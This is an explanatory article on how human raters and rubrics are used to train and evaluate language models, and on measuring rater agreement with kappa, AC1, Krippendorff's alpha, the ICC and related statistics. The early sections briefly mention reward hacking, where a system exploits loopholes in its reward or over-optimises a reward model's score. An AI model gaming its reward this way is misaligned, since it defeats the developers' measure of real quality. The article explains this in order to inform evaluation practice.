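# Scoring Rubrics and Rater Agreement in Human Feedback for AI: How Guidelines Reduce Disagreement and Whether They Hide Shared Bias

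## What do human raters of AI outputs do, and what is a rubric?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. A rater reads a request and one or more answers to it, then records which answer is better, how good an answer is, or whether it meets a stated requirement. Developers use these records to train models to give answers that raters score highly, and to test whether one model is better than another. Raters work from written guidelines. The rubric is the part of the guidelines that lists the criteria and the conditions for each score.

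A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but nobody has a program that checks whether career advice is good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of human judgement to this difficulty. The designer of a learning system has to supply a reward, a number that represents success, and for many tasks no one can write a formula for it. Formulas that look sensible often have loopholes, which a system tends to exploit during training (reward hacking). Judging an answer is also easier than writing one, so a rater can recognise a good answer without being able to produce it.

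### From one choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, gives the classic description of the procedure. One of its sample prompts (a prompt is the text that a user sends to a model) is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." Suppose that a model writes two answers, A with five ideas in a sentence each, and B with the same ideas at three times the length. A rater reads both and picks B, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

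OpenAI's raters, about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine answers at a time. This saves effort because a ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers gives 6 and ranking nine gives 36. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

OpenAI then fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y), as a prediction of how highly raters would score the answer. The fitting rule converts the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

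P(raters prefer B to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half. If B leads by 2, it is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair's term in this average is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. The formula includes no separate measure of quality, so the reward model learns only from which answer the raters picked.

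In the last step, the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, for which OpenAI had no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI subtracted a penalty when the model strayed too far from its earlier version, because optimizing too hard for a reward model's score can produce poor answers that still score highly. Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions, but these methods still depend on someone choosing between A and B.

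The rater's click on B slightly changes the reward model, which then serves as an imperfect substitute for the raters on tens of thousands of prompts they never judged. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their raters and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training group. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that the procedure had taught the language model the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than "human values" in any broader sense.

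### Ratings as a test

Developers also use this kind of rating to test models. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, its predecessor of the same size, 85% of the time (± 3 points). They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

Raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data also judged the result, so any taste they shared could shape the model and then make it look successful. OpenAI also hired a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A quirk of the first group is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't rule out a taste that both groups shared.

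More recently, raters have taken on a third job, which is to check AI graders, language models that apply a rubric in place of a person. AI graders are cheap and fast, but they may not grade properly. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, tests its grader on a "physician gold set", a reference set that comes from doctors. *CoVal* (2026), by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, tested scores from written rubrics by asking 982 people to rank new answers. People ranked the answer with the higher rubric score above the other in a little over 60% of the individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

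### What a rater records

A choice between two answers, or a ranking of several, is the simplest label to explain to a rater, and it needs no scale. One person may give an answer 5 out of 7 where another gives it 6, but both can say which of two answers they like better. Rezaei and colleagues describe single scores as the less robust kind of feedback. However, a choice alone doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was, or why. A numerical score records the size of the difference if raters use the scale the same way. With a yes/no criterion, the rater checks a narrow fact about one answer, such as whether it follows the user's length limit or contains violent content.

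OpenAI collected all of these for InstructGPT. Besides ranking answers, raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions on matters such as invented facts, harmful advice and sexual content. Early in the project, raters also judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues replaced that question with narrower ones because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody might eventually use the text. This change is a small example of rubric design. The narrower questions are easier to answer, but together they may not cover everything "harmful" means.

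In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) apply educational testing's names for these designs to language models. Holistic scoring gives one overall judgement. Analytic scoring gives a separate judgement on each criterion, such as accuracy or clarity. In the most detailed design, which they call atomic, every criterion is a yes/no statement, and the rater decides only whether it is true of the output.

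### Inside a guideline document

OpenAI published excerpts from the instructions its raters used for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. The excerpts are four years old, but they illustrate the usual parts of such instructions well.

The instructions begin by defining "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", and list criteria under each. A helpful answer, for example, uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask, and is not "overly long or rambling". Examples show how to apply the criteria in harder cases. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer corrects the premise, while an answer that it is "not totally clear" counts as misleading. A companion sheet for rating toxic text also describes each score: 0 is for text that is not toxic at all, 1 for text that is slightly toxic or that some people could consider toxic, and 2 for text that is toxic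 beyond doubt.

The most important rule in the instructions covers conflicts between criteria: "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." However, raters were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice or loan applications. For borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgement.

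Two careful raters can disagree about what words like "much" and "slightly" mean. OpenAI also changed the rule itself. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first while they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed the instructions carefully could have had to give the same pair of answers opposite labels under the two versions.

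### A rubric for every prompt

InstructGPT's raters used the same general document for every prompt. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses a separate rubric for each prompt and automates the grading. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) represents such a rubric as a set of criteria R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K} for a prompt x. It notes that rubrics are written in ordinary language, so ambiguous wording affects the training.

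HealthBench has this form. Each item in its rubrics, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, consists of a criterion, a number of points (negative for things that an answer should avoid) and a record of whether a given answer met it. Rezaei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, a firm that supplies data for AI training, had people write rubrics of this sort, with about 10 criteria per prompt for everyday requests and 18 for problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. An AI grader marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

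reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

For example, a hypothetical rubric has three criteria, weighted +9, +4 and −3. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns (9 − 3) / 13, or about 0.46, where 13 is the sum of the positive weights. Training uses this score directly, in place of the reward model's score.

Their own example shows how a rubric can leave out a difference in quality. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only item gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Of two answers that mention it, one adds the useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, so any number of graders could apply this rubric, agree completely, and miss the difference.

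AI models can also write the criteria. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's models used reference answers in medicine and science to write 7 to 20 items per prompt, which they sorted into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. Grading by machine costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which the AI grader cost about $12, on prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes/no criteria. The mean rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this was measured on the same prompts used to pick the best version of the model, so it probably overstates the gain slightly.

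An AI grader needs guidelines as much as a person does, and the guidelines are similar. The grading template in *JHealthBench-L* includes a rule that an answer passes a compound criterion only if it meets every part, and a worked example in which an assistant fails a criterion because it doesn't send someone to hospital.

This arrangement mostly shifts human judgement to deciding what belongs in the rubric, and people differ about that. Hitzig and colleagues had about 1,000 participants from 19 countries rank four answers per prompt, rate ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and write their own criteria if they wished. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one well-rated criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context, so no answer could satisfy both. The researchers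 also made a condensed version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which removes such conflicts from the rubric without resolving the disagreement among participants. They warn that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

### Five raters and a longer answer

Suppose the two answers about career enthusiasm are equally good because the extra sentences in B neither help the user nor get in the way. Five raters compare the answers on a form that does not allow a tie.

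Suppose five raters compare two equally good answers, A and B. Three might pick A and two pick B, and a week later some of them might choose differently. This is noise, error that varies from rater to rater or from one occasion to the next. With enough raters it averages out, so the vote approaches an even split and the reward model correctly learns to give the two answers about the same score.

Now suppose all five pick B because a longer answer looks more thorough. Five hundred raters with the same habit would also pick B. This is shared bias, an error the raters have in common, and averaging their ratings does not remove it. If the habit holds across many prompts, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model learns to write them.

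Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same item give the same result. Validity is the degree to which ratings track the quality they are meant to measure. The five votes for B are perfectly reliable but not valid, because the answers did not differ in quality. The developer, who sees only the labels, would likely mistake the unanimous vote for the best data in the batch and see the split vote as a problem. Agreement statistics measure reliability, but checking validity requires a standard other than the votes, and one is rarely available for career advice. Even the user's own opinion is usually missing. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

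Guidelines can favor either shorter or longer answers. OpenAI's 2022 instructions told raters to mark down rambling, and the template for AI-written rubrics in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns against criteria that a model could satisfy through "excessive length". But a prompt for scoring answers from 1 to 10 in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) lists "level of detail" as one factor to consider. Five raters who gave that factor a lot of weight might all choose B while following their instructions.

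The remaining questions are how much guidelines reduce disagreement between raters and whether the resulting agreement can hide an error that all the raters make.

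## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who choose between answers A and B by tossing coins will agree about half the time. If each of them instead labels nine answers in ten "safe" at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. Most other measures try to correct for chance agreement, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it.

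### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known correction in 1960. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Both pick A on 45 pairs and both pick B on 30. On 15 pairs the first rater picks A and the second picks B, and on the remaining 10 the first picks B and the second picks A. They agree on 75 pairs, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.75.

The next step is to work out how often they would agree if their choices had nothing to do with each other. The first rater picked A 60 times and B 40 times, and the second picked A 55 times and B 45 times. The chance that both pick A is then 0.60 × 0.55, and the chance that both pick B is 0.40 × 0.45. The expected agreement, Pe, is the sum:

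Pe = 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51

Luck accounts for about 51 matches and leaves 49 for the raters to earn. They earned 24 of those (75 − 51), or about half. Kappa is this fraction:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the word "chance" can mislead, because nobody observes Pe separately. It comes from a model of how raters would label if their judgements were unrelated, and a different model gives a different value for Pe.

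### When agreement is high and kappa is low

Now suppose the two raters judge whether 100 answers are safe. Both say "safe" 85 times and both say "unsafe" 5 times. They split on the other 10, with each rater giving the only "unsafe" label on 5 of them. Agreement is 90%, well above the first case. But each rater says "safe" 90 times, so Pe = 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

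Agreement rose by 15 points, but kappa fell. Because "safe" is so common in the second case, the raters would match on 82 items by chance. At most 18 more matches were possible, and the raters achieved 8 of them. One extra disagreement also lowers kappa more in the second case, by more than 0.05 compared with about 0.02 in the first.

Kappa can be zero or negative even when raters usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two raters scored summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5, gave almost everything a 4 or a 5, and never differed by more than one point. Their scores were identical 78.6% of the time, yet kappa was −0.11. This can happen if each rater gives mostly 5s and a few 4s, but the two never give a 4 to the same summary. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 wherever one of the two raters used a single label throughout, no matter how often the other rater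 chose the same label. If both raters use the same single label throughout, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. Kilem Gwet thinks that it is, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes his argument that kappa's formula for expected agreement is inadequate. His alternative, AC1, keeps the same outer formula but replaces Pe. For K labels, with π_k as the average share of label k across raters,

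Pe(AC1) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ π_k (1 − π_k)

With two labels, AC1's chance agreement can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes dominant, whereas kappa's Pe grows. In the safety example it is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88. A cruder fix is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), one of the measures in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026). For two labels, PABAK is 2Po − 1, so it gives no information beyond the percentage agreement.

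| Measure | A or B (first case) | Safe or unsafe (second case) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| AC1 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Kappa and AC1 give similar values when the labels are balanced but differ widely when one label is rare. On one yes/no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time, and their agreement was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1.

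Kappa's critics have a point, because kappa can change even when the raters' accuracy does not. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are unsafe, the raters agree on 90.5% of all answers and kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are unsafe, they agree just as often, but kappa falls to 0.45. It is therefore a mistake to compare kappas from two datasets, or from two criteria in a rubric, without checking how common each label is.

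The same example can also be used to defend kappa. When 5% of answers are unsafe, half of each rater's "unsafe" labels are wrong, because each rater wrongly flags as many safe answers as they correctly flag unsafe ones. That matters to a developer who wants to collect unsafe answers, and the 90% agreement figure doesn't show it. According to *Multi-Label Agreement*, Werner Vach and Oke Gerke argued in 2023 that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the original measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also supports correcting for chance, after finding AI graders whose labels overlapped heavily even though their agreement coefficients were near zero or negative.

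*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) best illustrates the defenders' case. Kraus and Kroll ran two classifiers that flag controversial questions on a set of 7,795. The classifiers agreed on 87% of the questions, yet kappa was only 0.09. One flagged 1,052 questions and the other 87, with only 64 flagged by both. AC1 on the same counts would be about 0.85. Someone who read only the AC1 value would conclude that the classifiers were nearly interchangeable, even though one flagged twelve times as many questions as the other.

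Kappa is therefore sound, but it measures something narrower than many readers assume, namely how well raters tell these particular items apart, given how often they use each label. A single coefficient can't show the agreement on each label separately, so the simplest remedy is to publish the four counts behind kappa. In the safety example, the counts show that when one rater says "safe" the other agrees 94% of the time, and when one says "unsafe" the other agrees 50% of the time.

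### Ordered scores, many raters and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. This makes sense for a choice between A and B, but on a scale from 1 to 5 a 4 is much closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

Here O_ij is the share of items that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for the gap between i and j. Linear weights use the size of the gap, so scores of 1 and 5 get four times the penalty of scores of 4 and 5. Quadratic weights square the gap, so the penalty is sixteen times as large.

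The choice of weights can change how strong the agreement appears. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa is 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The study had committed to quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, so it could not choose them afterwards for giving the highest kappa. It also reported the raw counts, which are easier to interpret than kappa when there are only seven items.

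Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by counting pairs of raters. If n raters label an item and n_j of them choose label j, the agreement on that item is

P_i = Σ n_j (n_j − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Fleiss' kappa compares the average agreement between pairs of raters with the agreement expected by chance. Suppose five raters, who form 10 pairs, each choose answer A or B in ten comparisons. All 10 pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, 6 agree when it is 4–1, and 4 agree when it is 3–2. If four comparisons are unanimous, three go 4–1 and three go 3–2, average agreement is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.70. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared overall label shares, which is 0.50 if A and B each win half the votes. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

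Fleiss' kappa pools the raters' label frequencies, while Cohen's keeps them separate. Both round to 0.49 in the A-or-B example, but they can differ more when raters use the labels at very different rates. On Kraus and Kroll's counts, Fleiss' kappa is about 0.04, compared with 0.09 for Cohen's.

Fleiss' kappa also requires the same number of ratings for every item, and rating projects often don't have that. Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

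α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it can be the squared difference. Kraus and Kroll needed this flexibility for a survey in which 80 people each judged only about ten of 50 questions, and they got an alpha of 0.21.

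If no ratings are missing and the labels are unordered, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact relation for yes/no labels from R raters on N items: α = κ + (1 − κ)/(NR). With three raters, 100 items and a kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001, so reporting both does not provide two separate checks of the result.

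For numerical scores there is also the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which starts from variance. Scores vary partly because some answers are better than others and partly because raters differ and make mistakes. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the answers:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six common versions of the ICC. One important difference is whether a constant gap between raters counts as error. Suppose one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same answers 3, 4 and 5. The raters never agree on a score but rank the answers identically. The ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, as is the "consistency" version of the ICC, but the "absolute agreement" version is 0.33. Consistency is enough for choosing the best of several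 answers if the same raters score all of them. Absolute agreement matters if each rater scores different answers, or if an answer has to reach a pass mark.

### What counts as good agreement?

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually taken from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They had no evidence that data become fit for some purpose at 0.61, for example. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

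Other fields use different thresholds. James notes that researchers in medicine and psychology often require an ICC above 0.75 to call reliability strong. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single rater's grade, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but below the level Krippendorff considers reliable. Agreement on the seven governance mechanisms was "moderate" or "substantial" depending on the weights. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, these bands don't apply to AC1 because AC1 and kappa are not on comparable scales. Using kappa's labels for AC1 will usually make agreement on the same data look stronger.

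Samples are often too small to place kappa in a single category such as "fair" or "substantial". A rough standard error for kappa is √(Po(1 − Po)/N) / (1 − Pe). For the first case, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.66, which covers "fair" to "substantial". For the safety case, the interval is about 0.12 to 0.77, so 100 answers with ten "unsafe" labels from each rater are too few to show whether agreement is slight or substantial.

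How much agreement is needed depends on how the labels will be used. Weak agreement on individual answers may be good enough to compare two models over thousands of prompts, because independent errors tend to cancel out. It is much less acceptable if one label decides whether a dangerous answer reaches a user.

### One rater or an average of several

Every coefficient so far measures how well one rater's label predicts another's. But many projects use the average or majority vote of several ratings, which is more reliable than any one of them.

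To see how much more, let V be the variance that comes from real differences between answers and E the variance that one rater's errors add. The reliability of one rater is r = V / (V + E). If k raters make independent errors, averaging divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is V / (V + E/k). Rewriting this in terms of r gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

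r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, five together have a reliability of 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. The gain from each added rater shrinks quickly. Two raters give 0.57, three give 0.67 and ten give 0.87, and it takes fourteen to pass 0.90.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for single raters and an ICC of 0.802 for its panels' mean grades. Given that alpha, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.80 for the mean of three raters. The ICC is the relevant figure for the paper's analyses, which use the panel means. If a developer trains a reward model on one label per comparison, the ICC would overstate the reliability of those labels, because individual ratings are noisier than panel means.

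The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so a bias they share can inflate its result, just as it can inflate every other measure of agreement.

### Asking the same rater twice

Two raters may disagree because they have different views or because each of them is inconsistent. Comparing their labels doesn't show which is the cause. Researchers can help separate the two by measuring test–retest consistency. The same rater labels the same items again, usually after a delay and in a new order, and the researcher calculates agreement between the two sets of labels with the same formulas used to compare different raters.

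Suppose two raters have identical tastes, and each picks the answer they prefer nine times out of ten. Each will repeat their own earlier choice on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and they will also agree with each other on 82%, so all of their disagreement comes from inconsistency. If each repeats their own choices 95% of the time but they agree with each other on only 70%, most of their disagreement comes from a lasting difference in taste or in how they read the guidelines. Clearer guidelines might fix a lasting difference, but collecting more votes per item is a better remedy for inconsistency.

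If the delay between ratings is short, raters may remember their earlier answers and look more consistent than they are, but over a long delay their views or the thing they are rating may change. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, held two psychiatric interviews with each patient, four to six weeks apart, and each interviewer took part in only one round. A changed diagnosis could therefore reflect the change of interviewer or a change in the patient.

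Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran something close to a retest for preference labels. Their 33 raters, graduate students in computer science, labelled 720 pairs of answers in two formats at different times. In one, they chose the better answer or said that neither was better. In the other, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, these matched the same rater's choices 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Two different raters who both used the choice format agreed almost as often, 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. This isn't a pure retest, because the question changed as well as the date, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation. Still, it suggests that a good part of the apparent disagreement between people would remain if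 one person did all the rating.

AI graders are much easier to retest than people because they don't remember the first attempt. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI graders score the same news summaries three times. Claude Haiku 4.5, run on a setting that removes most randomness, changed its score in about 2% of comparisons between runs, while GPT-6 Luna changed its score in about 25%. The low figure shows that a grader is stable, but a stable grader can still make the same mistake every time.

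### Splitting the variance

A score depends on the criterion as well as on the rater and the occasion. Some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, and a rater may be strict about accuracy but generous about style. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological and educational tests, covers all of these effects in one analysis. The researcher has several raters score several answers on several criteria, then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source.

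For example, suppose that the variance in a hypothetical set of scores adds up to 100 and splits like this:

- 30 from items: some answers are better than others.
- 10 from raters: some people are stricter than others.
- 20 from criteria: some criteria are harder to meet.
- 12 from raters ranking the answers differently.
- 8 from criteria ranking the answers differently.
- 20 from the remainder, which includes lapses of attention and anything else the study didn't separate.

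Only the first part is what the developer wants to measure. If the purpose is to rank answers, a strict rater does no harm as long as they score every answer, so the error consists of the last three parts. For one rater and one criterion, the reliability is 30 / (30 + 12 + 8 + 20) = 0.43. With five raters and four criteria, each part shrinks by the number of things averaged over:

30 / (30 + 12/5 + 8/4 + 20/20) = 0.85

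Unlike a single coefficient, this method lets the researcher compare designs before paying for them. Increasing the number of raters from five to twenty would raise the figure to 0.91, and increasing the number of criteria from four to sixteen would raise it to 0.90. If answers must instead reach a fixed pass mark, the strictness of raters and the difficulty of criteria also count as error, and the figure for the original design is only 0.71.

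The ICC is the simplest case of this method, with items and raters as the only sources of variation. Researchers have used a related method to split physicians' disagreement on the HealthBench medical test by source. The estimates need a suitable study design, however, because if each rater scores different answers, a strict rater and a batch of bad answers look the same in the data.

### What a report should state

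An agreement figure means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on AI graders and found that authors handled ties, refusals and "cannot assess" labels in different ways and almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. They propose an eleven-point checklist, which applies to human raters with almost no change.

The rating scale determines which agreement statistics make sense. On yes/no labels, five popular measures (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews coefficient) always give the same number, so a paper that reports three of them provides no more evidence than if it reported one. Cohen's kappa does add information. It is never further from zero than phi, and the gap between them grows as the two raters' rates of saying "yes" move apart. For Kraus and Kroll's classifiers, phi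 would be about 0.19, twice the kappa, because one classifier flagged far more questions than the other.

Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's two raters made the same choice on 59% of pairs, but agreement on the same labels rises to 81% if a "no preference" from either rater counts as compatible with any choice. A reader who doesn't know which rule was used could easily think that one project had much better raters than another. Forbidding ties doesn't solve the problem, because raters who find both options reasonable still have to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* treats this as a separate condition, in which more than one rating is correct but the form accepts only one.

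The treatment of "cannot assess" labels also affects measured agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch construct a table of 100 judgements in which each of two raters uses this label 20 times. Agreement is 71% and kappa is 0.42 if the researcher drops every item with the label, 70% and 0.39 if the label counts as "not met", and 60% and 0.37 if it stays as a third category. Dropping items also changes what the figure describes, because it probably removes the hard cases. The effect was larger in a real example from *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), where weighted kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.36 when "not applicable" counted as zero.

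Removing the items on which raters disagreed is more dangerous. Dsouza and Kovatchev's weighted kappa on preference scores rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when they left out the pairs with the largest disagreements, about 13% of the total. They describe the remaining data as high quality, but agreement has to go up when the disagreements are deleted, so 0.72 is weak evidence of how well the same raters would agree on new pairs.

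The level of aggregation matters most for rubrics with many criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine two criteria, one that 80% of answers meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and one that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but pooling all the decisions into one table gives a kappa of around 0.85. The pooled figure is higher partly because raters get credit for knowing that answers usually meet the first criterion but not the second. Two raters who guessed at random, marking the criteria as met 80% and 5% of the time, would have a kappa of zero on each criterion but a pooled kappa of about 0.58. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the pooled figure, the average across criteria and the agreement on each answer's overall result.

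Criteria also complicate the confidence interval. If a rater misreads one answer, they may get several of its criteria wrong, so 100 answers with ten criteria each don't provide 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A common solution is to estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole answers, keeping all the ratings for each answer together.

A report should specify whether its agreement figures come from before or after the raters settled their disputes. In many projects, two people label everything separately and then discuss their differences until they agree. This may well improve the labels, but agreement measured afterwards is necessarily 100%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 together, all from before the discussion. *Benchmark Contamination* likewise calculates agreement from the two raters' independent labels and bases its substantive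 results on the settled labels.

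## How much do raters disagree, and why?

In OpenAI's early work with human feedback, two people who compared the same pair of answers picked the same one just under 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Later projects have found similar or greater disagreement, and researchers still debate its causes.

### The early figures

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They had designed the task, so confusion about the instructions probably doesn't explain the other 40%. They attributed the disagreement partly to the texts, which were very similar and often came from a single model. Raters hired through Scale AI agreed with the researchers far less often.

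In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared pairs of summaries and agreed with each other on 72% of the training data. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The majority vote of three raters matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test.

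| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with hired raters, positive tone | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with hired raters, summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
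| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Second group with each other | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

The last column uses the kappa formula, assuming that a guessing rater would choose every option equally often. On this scale, 60% agreement on a four-way choice is about as good as 73% on a two-way choice.

One possible cause of the disagreement is that raters make independent mistakes. Suppose every rater and researcher picks the better summary with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.72 if p is about 0.83. The majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time and would match a researcher on about 78% of pairs, close to the actual figure of 77%. If the disagreement had come entirely from pairs so close that everyone guessed, the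 majority vote would have done no better than a single rater.

Independent mistakes by raters therefore fit the summary data well. A lasting difference in taste fits just as well, because the calculation gives the same result if 83% of people always prefer one summary and 17% always prefer the other.

### Later datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual labels from two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the gap between scores into a preference. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

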